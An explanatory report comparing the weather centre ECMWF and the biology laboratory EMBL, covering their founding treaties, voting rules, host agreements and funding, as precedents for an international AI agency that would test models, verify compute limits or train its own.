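# ECMWF and EMBL as models for an international AI agency with its own computing

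## What ECMWF and EMBL are and why AI agencies are compared with them

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) are scientific organisations that European states founded by treaty in the 1970s and still fund and govern together. ECMWF produces global weather forecasts. EMBL does research in molecular biology and keeps public databases that biologists use around the world. Both run large computing and data services for their members. Their record is relevant to AI because, since 2023, researchers, think tanks and, lately, heads of government have proposed international AI bodies, several of which would have their own computers.

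ECMWF and EMBL are both intergovernmental organisations, which means that states created them by treaty and govern them, in this case through a Council on which every member state has a seat. Each has its own legal personality, so it can sign contracts, employ people and hold money in its own name without going through any one country's ministry. By contrast, a single government can merge or close a national institute. An EU body such as EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys and co-funds supercomputers in European countries, is also different because it exists under EU law and has no treaty of its own.

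### A weather centre and a biology laboratory

ECMWF mainly serves national weather services. Its 23 member states and 12 co-operating states all receive its forecasts in real time and can use the archive and basic computing, but according to ECMWF's *Member States*, only full members can use the supercomputers. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 578 staff, with 305 in Reading, 222 in Bonn and 51 in Bologna. Some do research and others run a service around the clock.

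ECMWF collects 800 million observations a day from satellites, aircraft and other instruments, and its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System, uses about 60 million of them. The supercomputer first combines these with an earlier forecast to produce a consistent estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, including regions without measurements. The model then divides the atmosphere into a grid and computes how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation from each new state until the forecast reaches many days ahead. Small errors in the starting estimate grow with each step, so ECMWF runs the model many times from slightly different starting points. These runs are called an ensemble, and the spread of their results measures how uncertain the forecast is. The physics-based ensemble uses a grid spacing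 of 9 kilometres. The runs have to finish on schedule because a forecast is of little use after the day it covers.

ECMWF's computers run at about 30 petaflops (30 million billion arithmetic operations a second), and users submit about 900,000 jobs to them a day. Since February 2025 ECMWF has also run AIFS, a forecasting model trained on past data, alongside its physics-based model. The archive that supports both models holds 1.4 exabytes (1.4 million terabytes) and grew by 600 terabytes a day in 2025. In October 2025 ECMWF opened its whole catalogue of real-time data to anyone, free of charge. ECMWF says half a million people use its data services.

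ECMWF leases its supercomputers and has suppliers run them under contract. It is often said to own them, and *Who we are*, which refers to the supercomputer facility "at ECMWF", is easy to misread that way. *ECMWF Site Update* (Treiber, 2024), a set of slides from the centre, lists service contracts with a succession of suppliers, at that time the French company Atos. Each contract was usually meant to give about four years of operation. The centre still controls how the machines are used. Member states may use 25% of the capacity for their own purposes, and the centre decides what runs on the rest and when. An AI agency could have "its own computing" in this sense without owning any chips.

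EMBL dates from 1974 and is supported by more than 30 countries. It has its headquarters in Heidelberg and five other sites, in Barcelona, Grenoble, Hamburg, Rome, and Hinxton near Cambridge. EMBL's *Annual Report 2025* sets out five missions: research, services to scientists, training, work with industry, and the coordination of European life science. The report puts EMBL's staff at 1,990 full-time equivalents (a unit in which two half-time employees count as one), over three times the size of ECMWF's. They included 282 postdoctoral researchers and 232 PhD students. Income was €373.6 million, a little under half of it from member states.

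EMBL's site at Hinxton, the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), runs the data services. Laboratories around the world deposit the gene sequences and protein structures they have determined. Staff check each record, put it into a standard format and link it to related records. Other scientists can then search and download the data. The services also include the AlphaFold Database, which EMBL runs in partnership with Google DeepMind and which holds protein structures predicted by the company's AI system, AlphaFold.

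Biological data on this scale needs a lot of computing, but hardware is a small part of EMBL's spending. Of the €358 million EMBL spent in 2025, 67% went to staff and 6%, or roughly €21 million, went to equipment of all kinds, including depreciation. EMBL is therefore a useful example of how to fund and staff an international scientific body and run a data service, but it offers rather little evidence on how to obtain a supercomputer.

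### From a 2023 taxonomy to a "CERN for AI"

Much of the later discussion of AI agencies goes back to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate ("frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor whether countries follow them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and widen access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and supply them with "significant compute", engineers, and models obtained by agreement with AI companies.

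Only the AI Safety Project is defined as having large computing resources. The Collaborative might only buy access from existing developers. Ho and colleagues wrote that the Safety Project need not be intergovernmental, since so much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. It could therefore be set up without a treaty.

In Europe the idea became known by the slogan "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which is also a treaty body. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*. The same think tank later published the most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). It puts the cost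 at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The first members would be EU countries and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

People who use the slogan disagree about what it commits them to. Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen, and Morten Irgens want one physical centre with long-term public funding. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) also makes this case and warns against diluting or repackaging the CERN model. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* attributes CERN's growth to its convention, a binding treaty among governments, and says the Commission's own initiatives fall far short of that. Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* instead defends a distributed institute, to be called EDIRAS,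 and reports that scientists had reached no consensus on whether to choose a single centre or a distributed one.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up an intergovernmental AI body with its headquarters in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. In September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission among its supporters. Three weeks later, Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, wrote of more than 30 countries. The call's signatories also want to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states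 when AI systems cross agreed thresholds of capability, but they have not decided to found one.

### Four uses for the agency's computers

These plans need quite different computing facilities because the computers would serve different purposes: testing other people's models, verifying compliance with limits, doing safety research, or training the agency's own frontier models. A precedent that suits one plan may therefore be useless for another.

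Testing means running a company's model on a large set of tasks to find out, for instance, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) makes this the first job of an International AI Agency, which would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. How much hardware the job takes depends on the kind of access. Ho and colleagues point out that many tests work through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send queries to a model on the company's machines, which then do most of the computing. Research into a model's inner workings requires the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and an agency that held those would want machines under its own control and strong security.

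Verification means checking that nobody has broken an agreed limit, such as a cap on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training as the level at which several governments' rules or drafts called for extra scrutiny. The checks would begin with reports on how large data centres use their chips. Auditors might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, where a late reply would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would come later. Verification would matter much more under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because that agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability altogether.

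Nearly all the hardware that matters for verification is in buildings owned by others, so verification requires inspectors and trustworthy chips more than a big cluster. The chips are not ready, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals all depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governance would require, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

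An agency could also let scientists use its computers to study how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. Ho and colleagues call this the AI Safety Project. Chatham House has noted that no single, coordinated global institution does such research. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of their centre's computing and staff budget for this kind of foundational work, because they fear the money would otherwise shift towards quick applications. Of the four uses, this one looks most like EMBL, with resident and visiting researchers who depend on a shared service.

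The most expensive use of shared computing is training frontier models. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a single civilian project into which many countries and companies would pool their resources. Belfield describes a version led by the United States with its allies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), is written for the countries left out of such plans. It calls them "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would combine computing, talent and data to build competitive models together. The Paris Peace Forum, which published the memo, gives as the reason that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, also want middle powers to own computing and models jointly, but would begin with pilots in areas such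 as green energy trade and biosecurity monitoring.

In 2024, Belfield extended the trend of the time and estimated that by 2030 one training run might need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield adds that the case for these institutions weakens if better algorithms reduce the computing a frontier model needs.

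### Why these two bodies, and what speaks against them

ECMWF is not a standard example in this debate. Ho and colleagues cite CERN, the fusion project ITER, the International Atomic Energy Agency and about a dozen other bodies, but neither ECMWF nor EMBL. Belfield draws on models from the nuclear field. The legal comparison that Petropoulos and colleagues commissioned covers six organisations, including CERN, Euratom, EuroHPC and the Belgian research centre Imec, but not ECMWF or EMBL.

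In *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), a joint response to a European Commission consultation, EMBL and three other treaty laboratories (CERN, ESO and ILL) offered their expertise and governance models as "a solid foundation" for a shared European effort. ECMWF was not one of the four. The proposal concerned AI as a tool for science, and the EU's AI Factories, not the laboratories, were to supply the computing.

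The argument for the comparison therefore has to rest on what the two bodies do. ECMWF's central instrument is a computer that it replaces every few years, whereas CERN's accelerator complex serves for decades. ECMWF makes these replacements under a treaty, while about two dozen governments monitor the cost and a forecast is due every day. An AI agency with its own computing would operate much more like ECMWF than like CERN. EMBL is relevant because it employs research scientists whom industry also wants to hire and runs a public database built on a company's AI model.

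There are good reasons for doubt all the same:

- Weather data and gene sequences become more useful as more people hold them, while an agency in possession of a dangerous model's weights would have to keep them from almost everyone.
- ECMWF computes its own forecasts, but a testing agency or safety laboratory can do little until companies let it have their models, which Ho and colleagues expect to be hard to negotiate.
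- Safety research may go better close to the teams that build frontier systems, so an international centre could do harm by drawing the specialists away.
- States that compete over AI may suspect one another of cheating, and weather forecasting gives them little reason to.
- The plan of Petropoulos and colleagues works out at €10 billion or more a year, nearly thirty times EMBL's income in 2025.
- Petropoulos and colleagues themselves reject an intergovernmental organisation as too slow to set up, and prefer an EU joint undertaking because EuroHPC was at work ten months after its proposal.
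- Komaitis, who calls mandatory testing essential, would rather build up many connected centres of expertise than one central institution, on the pattern of the Internet, where separate organisations look after technical standards and the allocation of addresses.

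## Founding treaties, voting rules and host countries

ECMWF took about ten years to go from an expert report to its first operational forecast, and EMBL took about fifteen to go from an idea to an open laboratory. Ratification took a small part of that time. This matters because Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty body for AI mainly because they think it would take too long to set up.

### From first proposal to first service

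Much of the early detail on ECMWF comes from michalbrennek's *ECMWF*, a set of research notes on its founding. The notes are wrong in places. For example, their list of the first states to ratify contradicts ECMWF's own list. The dates from before the treaty was signed are therefore less certain than the later ones.

In October 1967 ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, named meteorology as one of six fields for cooperation. An expert group recommended a shared computing centre in April 1969, because no national weather service could afford the machine that longer forecasts required. In 1971 governments moved the project into COST, a wider framework for scientific cooperation, which allowed Sweden, Switzerland and Spain, which were outside the Community, to take part. Negotiators went through five drafts of the treaty from December 1971. In May 1973 they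 chose a site near Reading, with Denmark's bid in second place. Fifteen states signed the Convention on 11 October 1973, and Austria signed in January 1974.

The Convention could enter into force only when two-thirds of the signatories, including the United Kingdom as host, had ratified it and those states accounted for at least 80% of contributions on a provisional scale. ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol* lists thirteen original ratifiers, whose shares total 82.95%. Italy, with 11.75%, did not join until 1977. Without Italy, Belgium could have held up the treaty by delaying its ratification, although its share was 3.25%. Germany, with 21.12%, could have held it up even if every other signatory had ratified.

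The staff started work before the Convention was ratified. The first director, Aksel Wiin-Nielsen, began in January 1974, and the centre had a rented computer from August 1975, three months before the Convention took effect. The first operational forecast went out on 1 August 1979, four hours late because of trouble with the computer's operating system. The centre issued forecasts five days a week for the first year and daily from August 1980.

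EMBL began with a conversation in late 1962 between molecular biologists and the head of CERN about a similar laboratory for biology. The biologists first built up a programme of fellowships and courses, which governments agreed to fund before they agreed to a laboratory. Ten states then founded EMBL by an agreement of 10 May 1973. The main laboratory in Heidelberg opened in 1978, and in 1980 EMBL started the data library that later grew into its services at Hinxton.

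| Step | ECMWF | EMBL |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | April 1969 | Late 1962 |
| Signature | 11 October 1973 (4½ years later) | 10 May 1973 (over 10 years later) |
| Entry into force | 1 November 1975 (2 years later) | 4 July 1974 (14 months later) |
| First working service | 1 August 1979 (3 years 9 months later) | Heidelberg laboratory, 1978 (about 4 years later) |
| Total | A little over 10 years | About 15 years |

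The objection about speed is therefore only partly right. Most of the delay came before signature, while governments worked out what they wanted, and after entry into force, while the staff built the organisation. An AI agency could shorten the building phase by renting machines and hiring a planning team early, as ECMWF did, but the bargaining would be harder to shorten.

### Who can block a budget or a machine

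Every member state has one vote in ECMWF's Council, whatever it pays. A state loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owed for the current year and the year before, unless two-thirds of the other states decide otherwise. Article 6 of ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) contains four voting rules:

| Majority needed | Main decisions |
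|---|---|
| Unanimity | Admitting or expelling a state, dissolving the centre, moving the headquarters, cooperation agreements with non-members, extra agreements with member states on immunities |
| Two-thirds of states, which must also pay two-thirds of contributions | Annual budget and staff posts, four-year programme and its spending ceiling, costly property and equipment, optional programmes, work for third parties, distribution of data |
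| Two-thirds of states | Scale of contributions, staff rules and pay, appointment of the Director-General, long-term strategy, recommending treaty amendments |
| Simple majority | Everything else, such as electing the Council's president or appointing scientific advisers |

To buy or lease a supercomputer, ECMWF needs a double majority, counted by both member states and their financial contributions. The Convention applies this rule to equipment "whose acquisition or renting" involves considerable expenditure.

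The contribution shares in the Convention's annex show how the double majority works. Of the nineteen countries that took part in drafting the treaty, Germany had a share of 21.12%, France 19.75%, the United Kingdom 16.66% and Italy 11.75%, and the other fifteen paid 30.72% between them. If all nineteen voted on a new machine, the proposal would need the support of at least thirteen states that together paid at least 66.67%.

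No state can block the proposal alone, but any two of Germany, France and the United Kingdom can, since each pair pays more than a third of the contributions. Germany and Italy together pay 32.87%, just under a third, but they can block it if Ireland, which pays 0.50%, joins them. Any seven states can also block it by voting against it, and the seven smallest payers together contribute less than 7%.

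A large contributor with doubts about a purchase can let it through without endorsing it by abstaining, because Article 5 counts only votes for and against, and only the contributions of states that take part in the vote. If Germany and France both vote against the machine, its supporters have 59.13% of the contributions and lose. If France abstains instead, its contribution is not counted, and the same supporters have 59.13 out of 80.25, or 73.7%, and win.

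Governments used this provisional scale only to decide when the treaty would enter into force, and ECMWF now recalculates the shares every three years from national income. It has also grown to 23 member states. If all of them vote, at least 16 must support a proposal for it to pass, so eight can block it.

The centre can keep running even if members block its budget. If the Council has not adopted a budget by the start of the year, the Director-General may spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month, though no more than a twelfth of the draft budget, and the members must keep paying. Forecasts would continue, but the centre could hardly begin a big new lease. The blocking states therefore have much more power over growth than over the existing service. An AI agency with a duty to test models or watch for violations would want the same protection, since otherwise a few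 members could stop its work by withholding their votes.

EMBL's Council also gives each state one vote.

### Changing the treaty and leaving it

ECMWF has amended its Convention once. Member states discussed changes in 2002 and 2003, and Norway submitted a formal proposal in February 2004, according to a Council paper in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amending Protocol* (2006). The Council backed the proposal that June. Spain then raised the question of languages, which the Council settled in December. The Council adopted all the amendments unanimously on 22 April 2005, and they took effect more than five years later, on 6 June 2010.

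The delay follows from Article 18. Two-thirds of the Council can recommend an amendment, but every member state has to accept it in writing, so one slow parliament can delay it for all of them. The amendment enters into force thirty days after the last acceptance arrives.

The changes were useful but modest. They gave the centre an explicit right to do work that outside bodies request and pay for. They introduced optional programmes, which a group of members can propose and others can formally decline to join. They moved the four-year programme from the plain two-thirds rule to the double majority, which gave large contributors a veto over the spending ceiling. They also prepared for a wider membership. The five states that have joined since 2010 (Iceland, Slovenia, Serbia, Croatia and Estonia) were the first members that had not helped to draft the original treaty.

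Joining ECMWF can also be slow. Iceland became a member about three months after the Council approved its membership, but Croatia took more than four years. The Council approved Montenegro's membership in December 2020, but ECMWF still counted it as a co-operating state in its annual report for 2025.

The slow amendment procedure has done ECMWF little harm because the Convention contains so few technical details. It refers to "global models" and the necessary "installations" without naming a method or a size of computer, and the centre put its AI forecasting model into service in 2025 with no treaty change. An AI treaty would be safer if it set out the purpose and the voting rules and let the Council set the numbers. Its drafters would be tempted to be more exact, but if they wrote in a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for a training run, and better algorithms then made smaller runs dangerous,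 they might wait five years to correct it.

Any state may leave ECMWF by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of the second financial year after the year it is given. A state that gave notice in 2027 would leave at the end of 2029. It must still help pay for everything the centre committed to before then, and it loses its claim to the centre's assets. A departing host must also compensate the centre for property lost on its territory, unless a special agreement lets the centre keep using it.

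Article 21 contains a harsher clause. If departures raise the remaining members' contributions by a fifth, the centre dissolves unless those members vote, by the double majority, to keep it. On the 1973 shares, the departure of Germany or France would have triggered the clause. The United Kingdom's departure would have raised everyone else's payments by 19.99%, just below the limit. The clause protects small states from a bill they never agreed to, but it also gives the largest contributors a threat they can use in any dispute.

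### What immunity covers

ECMWF's property and income are exempt from direct taxes, and national courts have no jurisdiction over it. ECMWF's reasons are that no state should profit by taxing money the other members have paid in, and that no member's laws should take precedence over the others'.

A host agreement turns these principles into practical rules. The most detailed recent one is ECMWF's *Agreement between the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2024), which the two sides signed in December 2022 for the offices in Bonn. There is no supercomputer in Bonn, but several of the terms would matter a great deal to an agency that had one:

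- German officials may enter the premises only with the consent of the head of the office. In a fire or similar accident they may presume that consent.
- The protected premises include equipment that the centre possesses and uses, whoever owns it. A leased computer would therefore count.
- The authorities may not search, seize or confiscate the centre's assets.
- Protection of the archives covers all documents and recordings in any form, and the information in them. A lawyer could argue that this includes the weights of an AI model.
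- The centre may use encryption, and Germany may not censor its official communications.
- Germany waives its import and export restrictions on goods for official use.
- Germany must supply electricity, water and data lines on terms at least as good as its highest federal authorities get in Bonn, with the same priority if supplies fail.

In return the centre must respect German law, carry liability insurance and cooperate with the authorities to prevent abuse. Its staff cannot take employment disputes to a German court, so it must maintain an appeals board. If the centre and the government cannot settle a dispute about the agreement, either may go to arbitration. Germany cannot cancel the agreement alone. The agreement lasts as long as Germany is a party to the Convention, unless both sides agree to end it.

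Immunity creates risks for others, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Departmental Contingent Liability Notification (European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts HQ Project)* (2024) shows. The University of Reading is leasing land for ECMWF's new headquarters and feared that it could not remove an immune tenant when the 50-year lease ends. The British government had to promise to cover the university's costs, and estimated the legal and property part at about £500,000 before tax. Immunity would be a more serious problem with an AI agency, because a national safety regulator would have no right to enter and inspect a cluster on which the agency was running a dangerous model. The agency's treaty would have to provide for outside inspection.

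### Reading, Bologna and Bonn

Reading was ECMWF's only permanent site for four decades. By 2017 the building there could not accommodate a much larger data centre, and the Council held a competition to choose the location of the next one. Seven member states bid. According to Cineca's *ECMWF's new data centre*, a panel of international experts and representatives of member states compared the bids on finance, technical merit, environmental impact and ability to deliver.

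Italy offered a former tobacco factory in Bologna. ECMWF's *Press kit* (2017) lists the points in its favour, including two 10-megawatt power circuits that could later go to 20, groundwater cooling and space to expand. The region of Emilia-Romagna would design, build and own the centre, and ECMWF would run it. Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Il Tecnopolo di Bologna* puts the investment at €52 million, of which €40 million came from the Italian research ministry, €7 million from European funds and €5 million from the region.

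The Council chose the Italian bid unanimously on 1 March 2017 and approved the agreements on 22 June. It acted under the article that requires unanimity, so any losing bidder could have blocked the move by voting against it. Parts of the resolution look like reassurances to the other members, above all the United Kingdom. ECMWF (2017) repeated that only a separate Council decision could move the headquarters, and limited the staff in Bologna to about 20, all to run the data centre, with any increase needing approval. Bologna had 51 staff in 2025. The Director-General at the time, Florence Rabier, called the process "long, thorough and at times difficult" and warned that delays could affect the centre's computing. Italy planned to finish the building by mid-2019 but handed it over only in 2022.

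Bonn won another international competition in December 2020. The first staff moved into temporary offices in July 2021, two years before the hosting agreement entered into force. ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024* and the agreements themselves set out the terms at each site:

| Site | What the host provides | For how long | What ECMWF pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, present headquarters | Land and original buildings, upkeep of the exterior | Until 2029, after extensions in 1999 and 2019 | Upkeep of the interior, and its own extensions |
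| Bologna | Land and data-centre building, upkeep of the exterior | 25 years at first | All other repair and maintenance |
| Bonn, new campus expected in 2027 | Offices for up to 360 staff, a conference centre, maintenance | Rent-free with no fixed end; running costs for five years | Its share of running costs after that |

An agency that gets a free building still has to pay for its computing. In 2024, ECMWF spent £6.7 million on water, gas and electricity across its sites, more than three-quarters of its total spending on buildings.

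Brexit probably had little to do with the choice of Bologna. The Council voted after the British referendum of June 2016, but it cited lack of space and kept the headquarters in Reading. For Bonn, the timing and the office's work clearly suggest that Brexit was a reason, although the hosting agreement does not mention it. ECMWF runs the climate and atmosphere services of the EU's Copernicus programme, and after Brexit its Reading staff were working outside the EU. The Council picked Bonn three weeks before the United Kingdom left the single market, and the centre's auditors describe the office there as focused on EU projects.

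The United Kingdom remained a full member and kept its vote and the headquarters, because ECMWF had never been an EU body, but it had to compete harder to keep the headquarters. In December 2021 it promised the Council a new building at the University of Reading, at a cost of £93 million according to Physics World. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that the headquarters would "likely move to Germany" if the project failed, since the Bonn building had been designed with enough room. The department was asking for money and so had reason to stress this risk, and the United Kingdom could have vetoed any move, which requires unanimity. But without a suitable building to offer, it would have had trouble sustaining that veto for long.

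EMBL opened sites in several countries earlier than ECMWF did, and for scientific reasons. It put its Hamburg and Grenoble sites beside large sources of X-rays and neutrons, which its biologists needed and could not build themselves. The Hinxton site followed in the 1990s, next to a major genome-sequencing centre, and the United Kingdom has since paid extra for the data infrastructure there. Rome and Barcelona came later, each with its own research field. Like ECMWF, EMBL is independent of the EU, so Brexit did not end British membership or force the data services to leave Hinxton.

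### Choices for an AI agency

The founders would first have to decide whom to admit. A small group of like-minded states can agree faster and is easier to trust with secret model weights, but under ECMWF's rules it would be fragile. If five members paid equal shares, two could block any budget. If one left, the others' payments would rise by a quarter, which is enough to trigger dissolution. With twenty equal members, it would take seven to block a budget and four departures to trigger dissolution.

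A wide membership spreads the cost and has more authority, but every extra state must also accept each amendment. The choice should depend mostly on the agency's task. An agency that trains its own models or holds other people's weights has good reason to start with few members. One that verifies limits on AI development is of little use unless it includes the states that the others most want to check, however hard they are to negotiate with. ECMWF's mix of full members, co-operating states and optional programmes offers a compromise between a small and a wide membership.

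The case for a single host is mostly practical. Staff work in one place under one host agreement, and the agency does not have to duplicate its security. Using several hosts lets the agency benefit from competition between them. ECMWF obtained an Italian data centre, a German campus and a new British headquarters within a few years, after decades in which one country had provided everything. A second site also gives the agency somewhere to go if relations with a host deteriorate. If the agency does split, it makes sense to separate the machine from the headquarters, because few people need to be near the machine.

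Under terms like those in Bonn, a host could not enter the site, seize equipment or end the agreement on its own. But it would still control the roads, the power grid and the police, and the agency's remedy would be arbitration, which takes months at least. A government that believed an AI system was out of control could also use the clause on accidents to claim an emergency and presume consent to enter. A host's promises do not bind other countries, so Germany can waive its own export rules but cannot make the United States release the chips.

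Weather forecasting gives a host little reason to test any of this. Frontier AI might, if the host came to see the agency's cluster as a military asset or a danger to its own population. Founders who fear seizure could place machines in two countries and encrypt the weights, with the keys divided among several members. Founders more worried about the model than about the host might instead want the host to have a written right to cut the power in defined emergencies, with immediate notice to the Council. These aims conflict only in part, because a host can switch off a machine without gaining access to what is stored on it. The host agreement could therefore permit shutdown but forbid access.

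## Who pays: member contributions and outside money

ECMWF and EMBL both receive less than half of their recorded income from their member states. At ECMWF, two European Union programmes bring in more money than the 35 member and co-operating states combined. EMBL depends on research grants, some from a non-member government. The founders of an AI agency would have to decide how much outside money to accept, and what to do if it stopped.

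### ECMWF's income and spending in 2024

ECMWF reported operating revenue of £189.2 million in its 2024 accounts, including £16.6 million of tax that it collects from its own staff. The centre quotes salaries after tax, records them with the tax added, and keeps the tax as income. If it promises someone £60,000 and the tax is £20,000, its accounts show £80,000 of staff costs and £20,000 of revenue, although it pays out only £60,000. Because the tax adds equally to costs and revenue, the last column below excludes it.

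| Source of revenue, 2024 | £ million | Share of total | Share without internal tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member and co-operating states | 62.7 | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Externally funded work | 82.3 | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| Sales of forecasts and data | 12.6 | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Other | 15.0 | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Internal tax | 16.6 | 8.8% | – |

Most of ECMWF's "other" revenue is probably surplus from earlier years. In every year from 2019 to 2024 except 2022, it was within about £1.2 million of the amount ECMWF drew from earlier surpluses (£14.5 million in 2024).

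Two EU programmes provided £70.7 million of the external funding. Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, brought in £40.6 million. Destination Earth, an EU project to build detailed simulations of the planet in which users can test scenarios, brought in £30.0 million. The remaining £11.7 million came mostly from research projects, many of them also funded by the EU. According to ECMWF, the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, funded 49 of the centre's 66 active projects in 2025.

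In 2024 ECMWF paid £41.4 million, more than half of its money from Copernicus and Destination Earth, to companies, institutes and weather services contracted to do parts of the work. Without that money and the internal tax, the states' share rises to 48%. ECMWF calls its states "the principal sources of finance" in a fact sheet that lists £62.5 million from them in 2023 and £71.2 million from external organisations. That description is wrong for the centre's total income but about right for the money it spends on its own work.

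Spending in 2024, again without the internal tax, was £153.4 million:

| Spending, 2024 | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and other staff costs | 57.6 | 38% |
| Contractors on the two EU programmes | 41.4 | 27% |
| Computing | 24.1 | 16% |
| Pensions and medical cover after retirement | 15.3 | 10% |
| Buildings, including electricity | 8.8 | 6% |
| Other | 6.2 | 4% |

ECMWF spends less than a sixth of its money on computing, even though it is built around a supercomputer. The CERN for AI plan by Petropoulos and colleagues would spend at least 70% of its budget for the first three years on data centres. ECMWF is therefore a better guide to how states could share the costs of an AI agency than to how large those costs would be.

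### Have the members kept pace?

ECMWF's *Financial Regulations* (2026) base each member's share of contributions on its gross national income, the total income of its residents and firms. The Council sets the total that members pay. A country whose economy grows faster than the others' will pay a larger share, but the centre gets no extra money unless the Council votes to raise the total. New members also pay a one-off joining contribution, which they can spread over five years.

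The figures for earlier years in the next table come from ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account* for 2020 and 2022. The third column shows the states' payments in 2024 prices, adjusted using the United Kingdom's consumer price index, which rose by about 24% from 2019 to 2024.

| Year | States (£ million) | States, in 2024 prices | External funding (£ million) | Sales (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
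| 2019 | 48.0 | 59.6 | 54.7 | 10.3 |
| 2020 | 51.3 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 11.0 |
| 2021 | 51.2 | 61.5 | 49.1 | 12.1 |
| 2022 | 54.7 | 60.1 | 43.8 | 12.9 |
| 2023 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 71.2 | 13.7 |
| 2024 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 82.3 | 12.6 |

Member contributions to ECMWF rose by 31% in cash over five years, or about 5% after inflation. All of the real increase came in 2020. Between 2020 and 2024 the real value of contributions fell by about 1%, while the centre's staff grew from around 365 to 529. The inflation adjustment uses consumer prices, which are a rough measure of a computing centre's costs. For example, ECMWF's bill for water, gas and electricity fell by a quarter between 2023 and 2024.

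External funding grew faster than states' contributions but was much less steady. It fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022 and then nearly doubled in two years. The dip probably reflects the change from one seven-year EU budget to the next. The first Copernicus agreement ran out in mid-2021, and Destination Earth began only that December. States' contributions had no such dip. An agency that leases computers for several years at a time needs the income that pays for them to be at least as steady as those contributions.

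The Turkish Court of Accounts has audited ECMWF's accounts for 2025, but ECMWF's annual report for that year gives no income figures. Those figures will begin to show how opening the data catalogue in October 2025 affected sales, which had already fallen 8% in 2024, to £12.6 million. If all of that income disappeared, the states would have to pay 20% more to replace it. The loss could be much smaller if customers keep paying for fast, reliable delivery of data they could download for free.

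ECMWF could afford to open its data to everyone because sales were a small part of its income. An AI agency that financed itself by selling access to its models or test results would find it much harder to open them later, even if its members came to think openness was the point of having an agency.

### EMBL's many funders

EMBL's income of €373.6 million in 2025 came from a wider range of sources. *People, Processes, Places*, a chapter of EMBL's annual report, puts member states' regular contributions at 44%, or about €164 million, and their special contributions at another 3%, or about €11 million. External research grants brought in €72.7 million. A further 4% came from other grants, including contributions from countries in ELIXIR, a European network of biological data services. The remaining 29% came from donations, course fees, internal tax, payments from its sister organisation EMBO,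 and the canteen and guesthouses in Heidelberg.

EMBL says its member states provide the majority of its funding, although their shares of 44% and 3% add up to only 47%. The internal tax may explain the difference, because it counts as income but doesn't come from outside EMBL. If the tax raised at least €22 million, the states would supply at least half of the outside money. A tax of about 9% of EMBL's staff costs would raise that much, and ECMWF's internal tax is over a fifth of gross pay. So the member states probably do provide a majority, but only a small one.

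| Source of external grants, 2025 | Share | € million |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 20% | 14.5 |
| European Research Council (also EU money) | 18% | 13.1 |
| Wellcome Trust, a British charity | 17% | 12.4 |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 15% | 10.9 |
| Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (UK) | 6% | 4.4 |
| German Research Foundation | 5% | 3.6 |
| German research ministry | 2% | 1.5 |
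| Human Frontier Science Program | 1% | 0.7 |
| Funders not listed | 16% | 11.6 |

The EU is also the largest single source of EMBL's grants, at 38%, but this is only about 7% of EMBL's total income. At ECMWF, the two EU programmes alone supply 41% of revenue, excluding the internal tax. EMBL could lose any one funder in the table and still keep over 90% of its income.

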